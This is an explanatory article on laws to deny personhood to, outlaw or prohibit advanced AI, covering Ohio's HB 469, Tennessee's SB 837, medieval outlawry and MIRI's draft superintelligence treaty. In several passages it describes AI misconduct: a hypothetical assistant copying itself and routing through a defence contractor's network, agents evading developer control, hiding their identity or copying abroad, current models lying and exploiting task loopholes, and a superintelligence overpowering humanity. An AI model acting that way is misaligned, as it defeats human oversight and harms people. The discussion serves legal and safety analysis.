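# Outlawing Sapient AI: Legal Status, Prohibition and the Problem of Enforcement

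## What outlawing an artificial agent would mean

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. Existing agents write software, plan events and complete video games. The law treats them as ordinary property, and people or companies are legally responsible for what they do. Legal scholars, legislators and campaigners disagree about whether this arrangement could still work if agents reasoned and planned as well as humans. Some want statutes declaring that no AI system can be a legal person, while others want to make it a crime to build agents that capable. Others would let only registered agents operate, or would give some AI systems limited rights.

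"Outlawing AI" can refer to three different measures. A legislature can pass an exclusion statute, which denies AI systems any status as persons. It can pass a prohibition, which forbids people to build, run or possess a kind of AI system. Or it can impose outlawry, which withdraws the law's protection from the agent itself and shuts it out of lawful dealings, as medieval courts did to outlaws. An exclusion statute binds courts and officials but leaves every existing AI system lawful, so millions of agents could go on working as property. A prohibition binds engineers, companies and anyone holding a copy. Outlawry targets the agent, but banks, hosting companies and customers would have to carry it out by turning the agent away.

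### Persons and objects

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. Everything else is a legal object, which persons can own, sell or destroy. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) traces this division to ancient Rome and finds it in the legal systems of the United States, Europe and Canada. The division does not depend on whether something has a mind, since a company is a legal person and a chimpanzee is not.

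Simon Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) divides the grounds for legal personhood into instrumental and inherent. Lawmakers made companies persons on instrumental grounds, because a business that can own property and sign contracts in its own name outlives its founders and limits their potential losses. Human beings are persons on inherent grounds, because they matter in themselves, although for centuries the law withheld that recognition from slaves and, in large part, from married women. Campaigners have tried to extend the inherent ground to animals, including by asking New York courts to free two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko. The judges acknowledged the chimpanzees' intelligence but refused, reasoning that only those who can bear duties can hold rights. Critics answered that infants are persons even though they bear no duties.

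How secure the status is depends on which ground applies. As Alexander and colleagues put it, law constitutes a company but only recognises a human being. A legislature can take away a status it created for convenience. Courts dissolve companies, and they sometimes disregard a company's separate existence to reach the people behind it. International law leaves a state almost no room to take away a human's legal status. So a proposal to "give AI rights" might mean setting up a legal device that only has to suit everyone else, or acknowledging a being with claims of its own.

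Chesterman thinks that neither usefulness nor moral worth supports AI personhood today. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car, which owns nothing, should pay for the injuries it causes. He also finds no evidence that any system is conscious, and he warns against taking fluent speech as a sign of consciousness. A legislature could address the first objection by drafting the rule to require the artificial person to hold money or insurance, but the second depends on facts about machines that nobody yet knows how to establish.

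*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) does not accept that there are two separate grounds. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community assigns to solve practical problems, and it holds that the bundle can be split. An AI agent could be subject to sanctions without having a vote, just as someone may have the right to use a piece of land but not to sell it. Alexander and colleagues reply, in effect, that such mixtures have a bad history, since American law treated slaves as persons in some respects and objects in others, which led to incoherence and eventually war. Both positions allow a legislature to attach a selected set of rights to an artificial legal device. They disagree about giving a being with moral claims of its own only the rights that others find convenient, a case that arises only if some AI system turns out to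 have such claims.

### The present default

Alexander and colleagues report that courts and legislatures have classed AI systems as objects wherever they have ruled on the matter. The one famous exception is Saudi Arabia's 2017 grant of "citizenship" to a humanoid robot called Sophia, which Chesterman considers a publicity stunt.

When an animal or object causes harm, courts look for a person to hold responsible. A dog's owner owes damages for the harm it causes because the dog cannot owe them. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a 2025 American case about a car with automated driving, the question was what the driver and the company had done, since the car itself could not be at fault. Similarly, American statutes on electronic transactions already uphold contracts made by software by attributing the software's acts to whoever uses it. Chesterman compares this to a slip of the pen, which binds the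 writer.

The arrangement is harder to apply when nobody could have foreseen what the software would do. Philosophers and lawyers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that harm has occurred but no person seems to deserve the blame. Alexander and colleagues think courts can manage the gap for 2025 systems with existing tools such as strict liability, which makes a producer or owner pay without proof of fault. They doubt that classing AI systems as objects would still work for machines that closely resemble people, which humans might want to marry or name in a will.

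### Which minds, and which copies

A law about thinking machines has to define what it covers, so the distinction between sapience and sentience matters. A sapient system can reason, plan and understand its situation at about a human level or above. A sentient one can have experiences such as pleasure or suffering. It is possible to have one without the other. Most people consider dogs sentient but not sapient, and a future AI system might reason and plan at or above a human level without feeling anything. Nobody has established that any existing AI system is sapient or sentient.

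Arguments for prohibition mostly concern sapience, or superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Their proponents worry about what such a system could do. Moral arguments for rights concern sentience. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that practical arguments for rights require neither feeling nor consciousness, because a fine can deter any agent that pursues goals and changes its behaviour when a fine would interfere with them. Anti-cruelty statutes protect animals even though the law treats them as objects, so a legislature could forbid the mistreatment of sentient machines without making them legal persons.

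The other distinction concerns copies. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run. Each running copy is an instance, and one set of weights can support millions of instances at once. An agent at work is usually more than an instance, because it also has instructions, a memory of earlier steps and sometimes helpers built on other companies' models. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant in 2030 that creates seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection. The copies consult models from several other firms, and three months later federal agents arrive because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The culprit might be one agent, eighteen agents or a temporary team that no longer exists.

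Statutes have not yet settled what counts as a single AI agent. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, requires developers to assess the risk that a model will evade their control. Arbel and colleagues observe that it does not specify how to attribute an evasion when the model runs as millions of instances or shares its weights with other products. The unit a law targets changes what the law achieves. A ban on possession has to cover the weights, since they can be run again after every instance is stopped, but a ban on operation does not. A penalty meant to influence the agent has to fall on whatever carries its goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, one of whom takes the blame for everything either of them does. If the other does not care about her sister, punishment will never deter her. If each is content so long as one of them succeeds, they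 will arrange for the punishment to fall where it harms them least.

### Outlawry, old and new

In medieval England, an outlaw was a man whom an official order had put outside the law's protection. At first, anyone could hunt him down and kill him like a wolf. The legal history reprinted as *Section 66 Criminal Law* attributes the practice to the weakness of early law, which "could not measure its blows" and so cast out those who defied it.

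By the thirteenth century outlawry had changed from a punishment into a way of making people come to court. The National Archives' *Outlaws and outlawry in medieval and early modern England* describes the later procedure. A court first ordered the sheriff to arrest the missing defendant, up to three times in civil and minor criminal cases. If the sheriff could not find the defendant, he called for him at five successive sittings of the county court. A defendant who had not appeared after the fifth call became an outlaw, and the crown could seize his goods and land. Many outlaws were only debtors who had ignored the summons. To have the outlawry reversed, an outlaw had to surrender to a particular prison, appear in person, and plead either a pardon or a mistake in the proceedings. England abolished outlawry in 1879, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, and North Carolina kept unenforced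 outlawry statutes on its books into this century.

Outlawry might interest anyone concerned with software that no officer can arrest, as an old lawyers' anecdote suggests. In the story, an English court outlawed the King of Spain after he failed to answer a claim for money. No sheriff was going to seize him, but merchants in England owed him money, and as an outlaw he could not sue them for it, so his ambassador paid the claim.

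In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) use the term "outcasting" for enforcement that denies the disobedient the benefits of cooperation and needs no police force. They find it in medieval Iceland, in church law and in modern public law. For an AI agent, it might mean that no bank opens an account for it, no court upholds its contracts and no company rents it computing power. The threat is weaker if the agent has less need for those things, and it fails if the agent can obtain them under another name.

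Outlawry is an awkward fit for machines under present law because it took away the medieval outlaw's legal rights, and AI systems have none. An AI agent is protected from deletion by its owner's property right. Outlawing an agent today would therefore mean either overriding that right, so that others could lawfully delete or disable the agent, or forbidding people to deal with it. Neither step would wrong the agent so long as it is an object. If legislators ever recognised an AI system as a person on moral grounds, the modern doctrine of inalienable rights would rule out outlawing it, as Alexander and colleagues note of "civil death", a related punishment that stripped people of even basic rights.

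### Chesterman's four options

Chesterman lists four options for states as AI systems approach superintelligence. They could affirm human exclusivity by legislating that only human beings and their collective institutions may be legal persons, so that judges do not gradually decide otherwise. They could adopt prohibition and treat self-aware or self-replicating machines as contraband. They could grant functional recognition, which would let an AI system act for a human in limited fields such as trading or logistics, but never in its own name and always with liability traceable to someone. Or they could pursue adaptive governance, an international charter that coordinates standards so that one country's decision to recognise AI systems, or not to, does not disrupt the law of other countries.

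Supporters of exclusion statutes take the human exclusivity position. The prohibition position is self-explanatory, although Chesterman's version combines two very different tests. Investigators can observe whether a program copies itself, but they have no agreed way to observe whether it is self-aware. Functional recognition is closest to the view that only registered agents should operate. Chesterman does not propose a register there, but the purpose of a register would be traceable liability, and a rule excluding unregistered agents from commerce would be the closest modern parallel to outlawry. Adaptive governance fits the case for limited rights only loosely, because the charter would grant no rights but would keep the possibility open. Chesterman himself advises that states could make AI systems legal persons but are not obliged to, and for now should not.

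Chesterman takes his model for prohibition from fiction. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, humanity has revolted against thinking machines in a war called the Butlerian Jihad and lives by the commandment "thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind". Chesterman reads the commandment as political, a way to stop people from handing their judgement, and with it their sovereignty, to something else. He doubts that a real statute could define "likeness to a human mind" in terms of computation, and he expects a ban to push some development underground or abroad. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), by contrast, AI systems are legal within limits and must be registered. One holds a limited form of Swiss citizenship, though a family company owns its hardware. An international force, the Turing police, arrests humans who help an AI grow beyond its legal limits. In the novel,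 the AI kills the officers who arrest its human accomplice.

Licences, fines and bans all depend on a state's ability to compel obedience, which for software comes down to four questions. The first is whether inspectors can define a forbidden system and find it before it runs. A prohibition depends on this more than any other measure does. The second is whether anyone can shut a system down after it has copied itself to other machines. Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, suggested a digital death penalty for AI systems that break the law, but conceded that it would be hard to carry out on a system spread across several jurisdictions. The third is whether a bank or a website can tell that a customer is an AI agent, and which one, if the agent hides it. Registration is worth little if they can't. The fourth is who pays for the damage when, as in a case that Leibo and colleagues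 imagine, an agent has been earning its own server costs for years and its owner is dead.

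## The view that no AI should be a legal person

Supporters of exclusion statutes want the law to establish now that people and companies answer for what AI systems do, however capable those systems become. Legislators in 12 American states have introduced such bills since 2022, and four states have enacted one, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), an essay that opposes them. The sponsors' reasons vary, and some are religious, but sponsors in Ohio, Oklahoma and Kentucky all make the practical argument that the makers and users of an AI system could blame it for their own wrongs if the law treated it as a person.

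### The blame-shifting argument

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant gave a scholarly version of this argument in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). Chesterman draws on them for his example of a self-driving car that owns nothing. Someone injured by the car would win a judgment but collect no money, while the manufacturer would gain a defence because the car itself could be legally at fault.

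Company law already has a problem of this kind, because some owners abuse limited liability. But a court can usually trace a company's decisions to people within it, whereas an AI system has no people in it. Chesterman fears that engineers would build autonomy into a system and then disclaim control over what it did. The better the system reasoned for itself, the more believable the disclaimer would be, so the worry grows as AI systems approach sapience.

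Requiring an artificial person to carry insurance would do little to justify making it a legal person, since someone has to fund the insurance and the law can just as well require the manufacturer to do so. Chesterman prefers to make software traceable and to place strict duties of oversight on people, who would also have to provide financial security against harm. The victim could then claim the same money, and the manufacturer could not shift liability to an artificial defendant. This works less well for an ownerless agent, since no manufacturer or owner is available to pay.

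The sponsors put the point more bluntly. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Representative Cody Maynard of Oklahoma compares AI to a hammer and says he wants to stop companies from blaming it for accidents. In Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), Thaddeus Claggett, an Ohio Republican, says that "the human is responsible before the court". LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* reports that Adrielle Camuel, a Lexington Democrat (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*), wants to prevent criminal defendants from naming an AI system as the responsible party.

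Other arguments against AI personhood would hold even if every artificial person carried full insurance. AI Frontiers concedes that a powerful agent might use property and contracts to gain wealth or political influence at human expense. If AI systems could vote, a company could create voters by copying them. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) also rejects personhood on moral grounds, arguing that human-like rights require consciousness, which the architecture of current neural networks makes unlikely. It adds that even if current systems were conscious, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, partly because they increasingly work as swarms.

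These are arguments against granting personhood, which no American state has done. The case for legislating now is that American judges can arguably make law through their decisions, so a court might one day recognise an AI system as a legal person without any vote in a legislature. According to AI Frontiers, preventing this is the statutes' main effect. Supporters can add that wrongly granting personhood would be harder to correct than wrongly withholding it. Chesterman observes that the class of legal persons rarely shrinks, and it would be hard to remove personhood from an AI system that already had property, contracts and creditors.

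### From river rights to chatbots

The first exclusion statute, Idaho's HB 720, was only incidentally about AI. Tammy Nichols, then a state representative, introduced it in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It denied legal personhood to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment as well as to AI systems, and most of the public discussion concerned environmentalism and animal rights. North Dakota and Utah passed similar laws in the next two years.

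River rights also prompted a bill in Washington State. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, a critical essay published in The Regulatory Review in June 2026, recounts that voters in Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights in November 2024. Three months later, Representative Hunter Abell introduced a bill to outlaw legal status for nonhuman entities, including AI. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri exclude the same eleven categories. The list in Missouri's *HB 2286* includes AI, weather, plants and astronomical objects.

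Since 2025, more of the bills have dealt with AI directly. Missouri's *HB 1769* and its counterparts in Ohio and Wisconsin declare AI systems non-sentient and list things they may not do. Tennessee instead changed the definition of one word.

Tennessee's bill, SB 837, became law in April 2026, although some sources describe it as unsigned or pending. Its action history, as reproduced by the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, shows that it became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April. The law firm Orrick gives 23 April as the effective date, which falls within the ten days Governor Bill Lee had to act after receiving the bill on 15 April. AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) also reports that Lee signed it that month. Another page on the same site, *News Tennessee AI Personhood Bill SB 837 2026* (2026), had the bill awaiting Lee's signature on 26 April, but that page was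 probably a few days out of date. The Regulatory Review still listed the bill as pending in June 2026.

Ohio's bill is still in a committee that its sponsor, Claggett, chairs. News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* reports that after the November 2026 election Claggett considered none of his committee's eight AI bills ready for a vote. Legislators have until mid-December to pass them.

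| State | Measure | Effect on AI systems | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | HB 720 | Bars legal personhood | Law since 2022 | AI Frontiers |
| North Dakota | 2023 statute | Bars legal personhood | Law since 2023 | AI Frontiers |
| Utah | 2024 statute | Bars legal personhood | Law since 2024; court challenge pending in June 2026 | The Regulatory Review |
| Tennessee | SB 837 | Excludes AI, software and machines from the word "person" | Law since April 2026; passed 26–6 and 93–2 | FastDemocracy |
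| Oklahoma | 2026 House bill | Denies personhood | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026; not among the four enacted laws in September | The Regulatory Review; AI Frontiers |
| Ohio | HB 469 | Declares non-sentience, denies personhood and assigns liability | In committee | News 5 Cleveland |
| Missouri | HB 1769 and HB 2286 | Two separate bills, both denying personhood | Not among the four enacted laws in September 2026 | AI Frontiers |
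| Wisconsin | AB 959 | Declares AI not conscious and bars marriage and other legal rights | Not among the four enacted laws in September 2026 | AI Frontiers |
| Washington and South Carolina | Bills with the eleven-category list | Bar legal personhood | Pending in June 2026 | The Regulatory Review |
| Kentucky | Bill request | Would exclude AI from "person" | For the 2027 session | LEX 18 |

### Ohio's House Bill 469

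Claggett's bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, tries to do far more than deny AI legal personhood. It begins by defining AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, such as learning or problem solving, and produce outputs by computation, whether or not people call it a superintelligence. Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, told legislators that this definition would also cover spellcheck and satellite navigation. Such breadth is harmless in the clause on personhood, since nobody wants to make a spellchecker a person, but it means the clauses on liability would apply to the makers and users of a great deal of ordinary software.

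The bill also declares AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under Ohio law, denies them any form of legal personhood, and says that nobody may consider them conscious or self-aware. An AI system cannot marry a human or another AI system, and any attempt to do so has no legal effect. The comedian Stephen Colbert mocked this clause on television, and Claggett replied by citing a Japanese woman who had just held a wedding with an AI boyfriend. The marriage ban also has the practical purpose of keeping an AI system from making medical or financial decisions as somebody's spouse.

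The bill also bars AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers, and makes any such appointment void. AI Frontiers suggests that without such a clause, it might be possible to set up an ordinary company and let AI agents that are not legal persons run it. Ohio's wording would not obviously stop a human director from approving whatever an agent recommended.

AI systems could not own property either, including financial accounts and digital assets. Whatever an AI system generates or manages would belong to the person responsible for its development, deployment or operation. The developer, deployer and operator may be three different companies, and the bill does not rank their claims.

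The bill holds the "owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for harm, even where someone misused the system. Developers and manufacturers may be liable for defects, but not for a user's misuse unless the injured person proves negligence or a design defect. The definitions blur this division because "owner" includes anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates a system, which makes a developer an owner too. A court would have to decide whether a developer that sold the system had "directed or employed" it.

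Owners must also supervise any system that could reasonably be expected to affect welfare, property or public safety, and failing to do so may count as negligence. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" is no excuse by itself. After a death, a serious injury or major property damage, owners or developers must notify the relevant authorities, which the bill does not name. Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, the legislature's own legal summary, points out that the bill defines "emergent properties" as behaviour that a system's creators neither programmed nor anticipated, but then never uses the term. Such behaviour makes blame hard to assign, and the bill has no special rule for it.

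A further clause deals with shell companies. A developer that wants an assetless defendant doesn't need an artificial person, because it can put its AI system into a subsidiary with no money. The Ohio bill would let an injured person reach a parent company or key stakeholder by proving one of three things:

- The owners deliberately left the AI subsidiary short of money to evade damages.
- They used the corporate structure to hide or deflect liability.
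- The parent controlled decisions about the AI while using layers of companies to shield itself.

This is the blame-shifting argument applied to ordinary companies, and legislatures could enact it without mentioning AI personhood. The drafting is cautious, though. Ohio's clause exempts parent companies and stakeholders from this liability unless the claimant proves one of the exceptions, while Missouri's parallel bill lets courts hold them accountable in the same circumstances.

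Witnesses disagreed about the effect. TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies, called the liability provisions "an existential risk" for developers and argued that product liability law already covers defective design. Scott replied that product liability law generally does not cover software, because it is not tangible property. He warned that the burden could be prohibitive for open-source developers and asked for an exemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the bill because he thought it would stop companies from disowning the acts of their agents.

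### Denying a status and declaring a fact

A legislature creates legal statuses, so it can deny legal personhood to AI systems, as it could to rivers. This power may have limits. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brought the chimpanzee cases, has challenged Utah's exclusion law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. But that case concerns which branch of government decides, not whether a state may deny AI systems personhood.

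Whether an AI system has experiences is a question of fact that legislators cannot settle by vote. Claggett has said that his bill tries to define "what will forever and always be non-sentient". He bases his confidence on the doctrine of *imago Dei*, which holds that God made only humans in his own image. The Regulatory Review agrees that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But it also cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance that machines would have some inner experience within ten years was 25 to 30 percent. These researchers mostly build AI and do not study consciousness, so their opinions are weak evidence about machines. The survey does show that a declaration covering every future system goes beyond what researchers agree on.

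The declaration can also be read more narrowly, as an instruction to courts. The phrase "for all purposes under the laws of this state" allows this reading, since the law often requires judges to assume something for convenience. The clause would then prevent a judge from applying a rule about sentient beings to an AI system, regardless of the scientific evidence. It would not help an injured person recover damages, because who pays does not depend on sentience. The law allows people to sue companies, which feel nothing, but not dogs, which feel pain.

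Tennessee's law denies AI systems legal personhood without taking a position on what they feel. Mark Pody, the bill's Senate sponsor, had argued in Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) that states should define what life is and distinguish machines from "God-created life". The bill as introduced defined both "life" and "natural person". According to LegiList's *SB 837*, a Senate amendment replaced these definitions with one rule, that "person" in the Tennessee Code does not include AI, software or machines.

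Scott proposed a different change to Ohio's wording, replacing "sentience" with "consciousness" because animals are sentient but nobody treats them as rational decision-makers. By consciousness he means autonomy, reflective thought and self-awareness, which is closer to sapience. His version might hold up less well over time. Researchers have no agreed test for feeling, but they can test planning and reasoning, so a law declaring that AI systems lack such abilities could become demonstrably false.

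### Review and repeal

The main objection to the exclusion laws is that they apply today's judgement to machines that don't exist yet. The Regulatory Review finds that none of the laws provides for scientific review, distinguishes current AI systems from later ones, or has a sunset clause, which would end the law unless the legislature renewed it. AI Frontiers adds that some kind of legal status might eventually make advanced agents easier to hold accountable, and that a blanket ban would rule it out before anyone had studied it. AI Frontiers favors narrow prohibitions instead, for example on AI voting or on human marriages to AI systems.

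These are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal, so The Regulatory Review overstates their effect when it calls the closure permanent. Chesterman, who opposes AI personhood for now, notes that the law can "conjure persons at will", and a state could do so for an AI system by amending the same section of its code. He also thinks that the law should leave AI personhood possible in the future, and these statutes do.

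AI Frontiers is right that laws can be difficult to repeal. A legislature must find time for the subject and a majority willing to vote for something that opponents will call robot rights. Until then, judges cannot adapt the law case by case, although supporters regard this restriction as the purpose of the statute. The law may also discourage inquiry. The Regulatory Review compares the bills to a 1996 act of Congress that stopped the Centers for Disease Control from using its funds to promote gun control. The act did not forbid research on gun violence, yet funding for that research fell by 96 percent. The comparison is loose, as the essay partly admits, because the AI bills place no conditions on research funding.

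Supporters would lose little by accepting a sunset clause. Under the essay's proposal, Oklahoma's bill would deny personhood immediately and lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it. Another proposal would require a legislative review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had materially changed. Both would still stop companies from blaming their software today. The risk of a sunset clause for supporters is that a distracted legislature could let the exclusion lapse without deciding to. A review requirement avoids this because the exclusion stays in force while legislators reconsider it.

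### What exclusion leaves untouched

An exclusion statute does not make any AI system illegal. A company in Tennessee may build, sell and run the same agents as before SB 837, and Orrick's summary of the law lists no penalties. Even Ohio's much longer bill requires no licence and gives no official the power to search a data centre or order a shutdown. Its duty to report serious incidents applies only after the damage and depends on an owner or developer coming forward. If an agent copied itself to another country, or hid from a bank that it was an AI, the law would still class it as an object, but that would not help anyone find or stop it. Ohio's property clause would make the agent's bank balance legally someone else's, but would not give that person access to the account.

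These laws also do not address some of the harms that sponsors mention. Supporters of Tennessee's bill cited teenagers who died by suicide after forming attachments to chatbots, but a definition of "person" does not change what a chatbot may say to a child. A separate Ohio proposal, House Bill 524, would impose civil penalties of up to $50,000 per violation on developers whose models encourage self-harm or violence.

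Exclusion does more for accountability, but a definition alone leaves the hardest part unresolved. It prevents a company from naming its AI system as a defendant, but the company can still argue that it took reasonable care and could not have foreseen what happened. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, told SAN that a more pressing uncertainty is whether a chatbot is a product or a service, because the liability rules differ greatly. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would settle this by classing chatbots as consumer products, and would make providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The bill was still in committee in November 2026. It would do more for an injured user than declaring that the chatbot is not a person, although the user would still need a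 provider they could find and sue.

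## The view that building such systems should be forbidden

Supporters of prohibition want to stop people from building certain AI systems. Liability law compensates people after something has gone wrong, which supporters think would be too late for the harms they worry about most. Some fear a system that would kill everyone, leaving no one to compensate, and others fear that the system itself would be the victim. The two groups disagree about which systems to ban.

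### The argument from danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, made the starkest version of the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that humanity will die out if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Four of their MIRI colleagues drafted a treaty to prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts with how engineers make AI models.

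A modern model's behaviour depends on hundreds of billions of weights or more, set by an automated training process rather than by programmers. No one can tell from these weights why the model made a particular choice or how it will act in unfamiliar situations, so engineers cannot give it a chosen goal by editing them. Models are also getting better at pursuing goals through long tasks. A system capable enough to overpower humanity might have a goal that nobody intended. It might then kill people deliberately, perhaps to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing its goal.

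The argument so far supports careful testing as much as a ban. The case for a ban also depends on the claim that the hardest problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Developers can correct or withdraw today's models when they misbehave, but they could not withdraw a system that had already overpowered them, and tests on weaker systems might not have revealed the problem.

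As evidence, Scher and colleagues point out that current models sometimes lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. This shows that training methods are unreliable, but not that a far more capable model would have goals incompatible with human survival, and they do not claim to prove that developers will fail. Their case for a treaty does not depend on such proof, because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. Their reason is that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

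Supporters of a ban cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, and all of them were guessing about something that has never happened. Uncertainty alone does not defeat the argument. An opponent has to show that the chance is far below 10 percent, that a ban would not reduce it, or that the benefits justify the risk.

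In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a Statement on Superintelligence. People could sign it without believing that extinction was likely. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Because both conditions must be met, voters could keep the ban in place even if scientists agreed that a design was safe. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree or how much public support is enough, so a legislature that adopted these conditions would have to decide.

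### The argument from suffering

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a different ban, a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that directly aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argued that a conscious machine might suffer, and that nobody has a theory of consciousness good enough to determine which machines would. The harm could also be very large, because every running instance of a conscious model might suffer.

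Metzinger wanted further research to refine the moratorium, and he accepted that the results might justify ending it before 2050, extending it past then, or allowing some kinds of machine experience but not others.

The word "knowingly" would cause problems in a statute. If it means that a developer must believe consciousness is a real possibility, the rule rewards companies that avoid investigating the question. The rule might apply to most of the industry if expert belief in that possibility is enough, because a prosecutor could argue that every developer knows of surveys like the one The Regulatory Review cites, in which AI researchers took the possibility seriously.

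Metzinger's ban would still allow an unfeeling system that could overpower humanity, and a simple machine that feels pain would be legal under a ban on superintelligence. The arguments could also conflict once someone has built an illegal system, because people worried about danger would want to delete it immediately, while those worried about its welfare would first ask whether deletion would wrong it.

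### The MIRI draft agreement

The treaty by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025 with a conference version in July 2026, is the fullest legal text for a ban. MIRI's *Summary* goes through its fifteen articles in order. Article I prohibits signatories from developing or deploying superintelligence and from permitting anyone in their jurisdiction to work towards it. Signatories need not enforce the ban against other states, but they must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to do so.

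*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a separate text on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, has a wider Article I. The article also forbids activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, because nobody knows which advance would produce it. Under another clause, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. An inspector would then have to prove only that the training took place, not what the developer intended.

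The MIRI draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations used. It prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and further training of an existing model above 10²³. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must both approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and an international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, can pause them. Smaller runs need no permission. The limits are strict by the standards of 2025. Training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in public use, would take about four times the 10²⁴ limit.

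Owners of large groups of AI chips would have to move them into monitored facilities. This would include even a cluster that cost about $500,000 in 2025, roughly what a well-funded university laboratory might own. The Coalition Technical Body would track new chips from the factory onwards and could have a facility closed if it could not verify what the chips were doing.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less computing power. The restricted areas include more efficient training of general-purpose models, training spread across many locations, and faster AI chips. Scientists could still work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation. Each signatory would need an agency to enforce the rules, aided by interviews and protected whistleblowers. MIRI cites precedents including the American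 Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some nuclear information secret as soon as anyone produced it.

This part of the draft covers sapient systems as well as superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds a human-level AI that could automate AI research, because they fear it could produce a superintelligence within months or a few years.

Article XII lets signatories act against any state or group, whether or not it has joined the agreement, if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. They can restrict its trade and assets, deny visas to its people and appeal to the UN Security Council. If they have exhausted these alternatives, or in an emergency, they can carry out cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. They must limit harm to others, explain their reasons publicly and stop once the forbidden work stops.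 The text on the book's website adds a standing penalty for not joining, by allowing only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision.

MIRI cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for lawful military action. Chapter VII allows the Security Council to authorise force and preserves each state's right to defend itself against an armed attack. Training a model is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense, and a state that never signed the agreement has not consented to strikes under it. Without the Security Council's authorisation, the attackers would have to rely on an unusually broad reading of self-defence.

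A signatory could leave after giving twelve months' notice. During that time, the other parties could act to ensure that it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities, end the American lead in AI, risk leaking secrets during inspections, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks, possibly for decades, because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous. They also acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement.

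### Bills in London and Washington

Members of the British and American legislatures introduced bills to ban superintelligence in September 2026. Neither bill has become law. Both are based on the argument from danger, and neither ControlAI's text of the British bill nor the American sponsors' summary mentions machine suffering.

On 8 January 2026, a peer in the House of Lords urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the Commons on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence by the damage a system could do to national security if it overpowered or evaded human authorities.

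The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written by the group ControlAI, would make it a crime to develop superintelligence intentionally or recklessly. An individual could receive a life sentence. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and after a conviction the court would normally order the weights and every copy destroyed. Hoping to benefit people or following a voluntary safety code would be no defence. The same penalties would apply to automating AI research without human approval of each stage, so a company could commit a serious offence long before it built a superintelligence.

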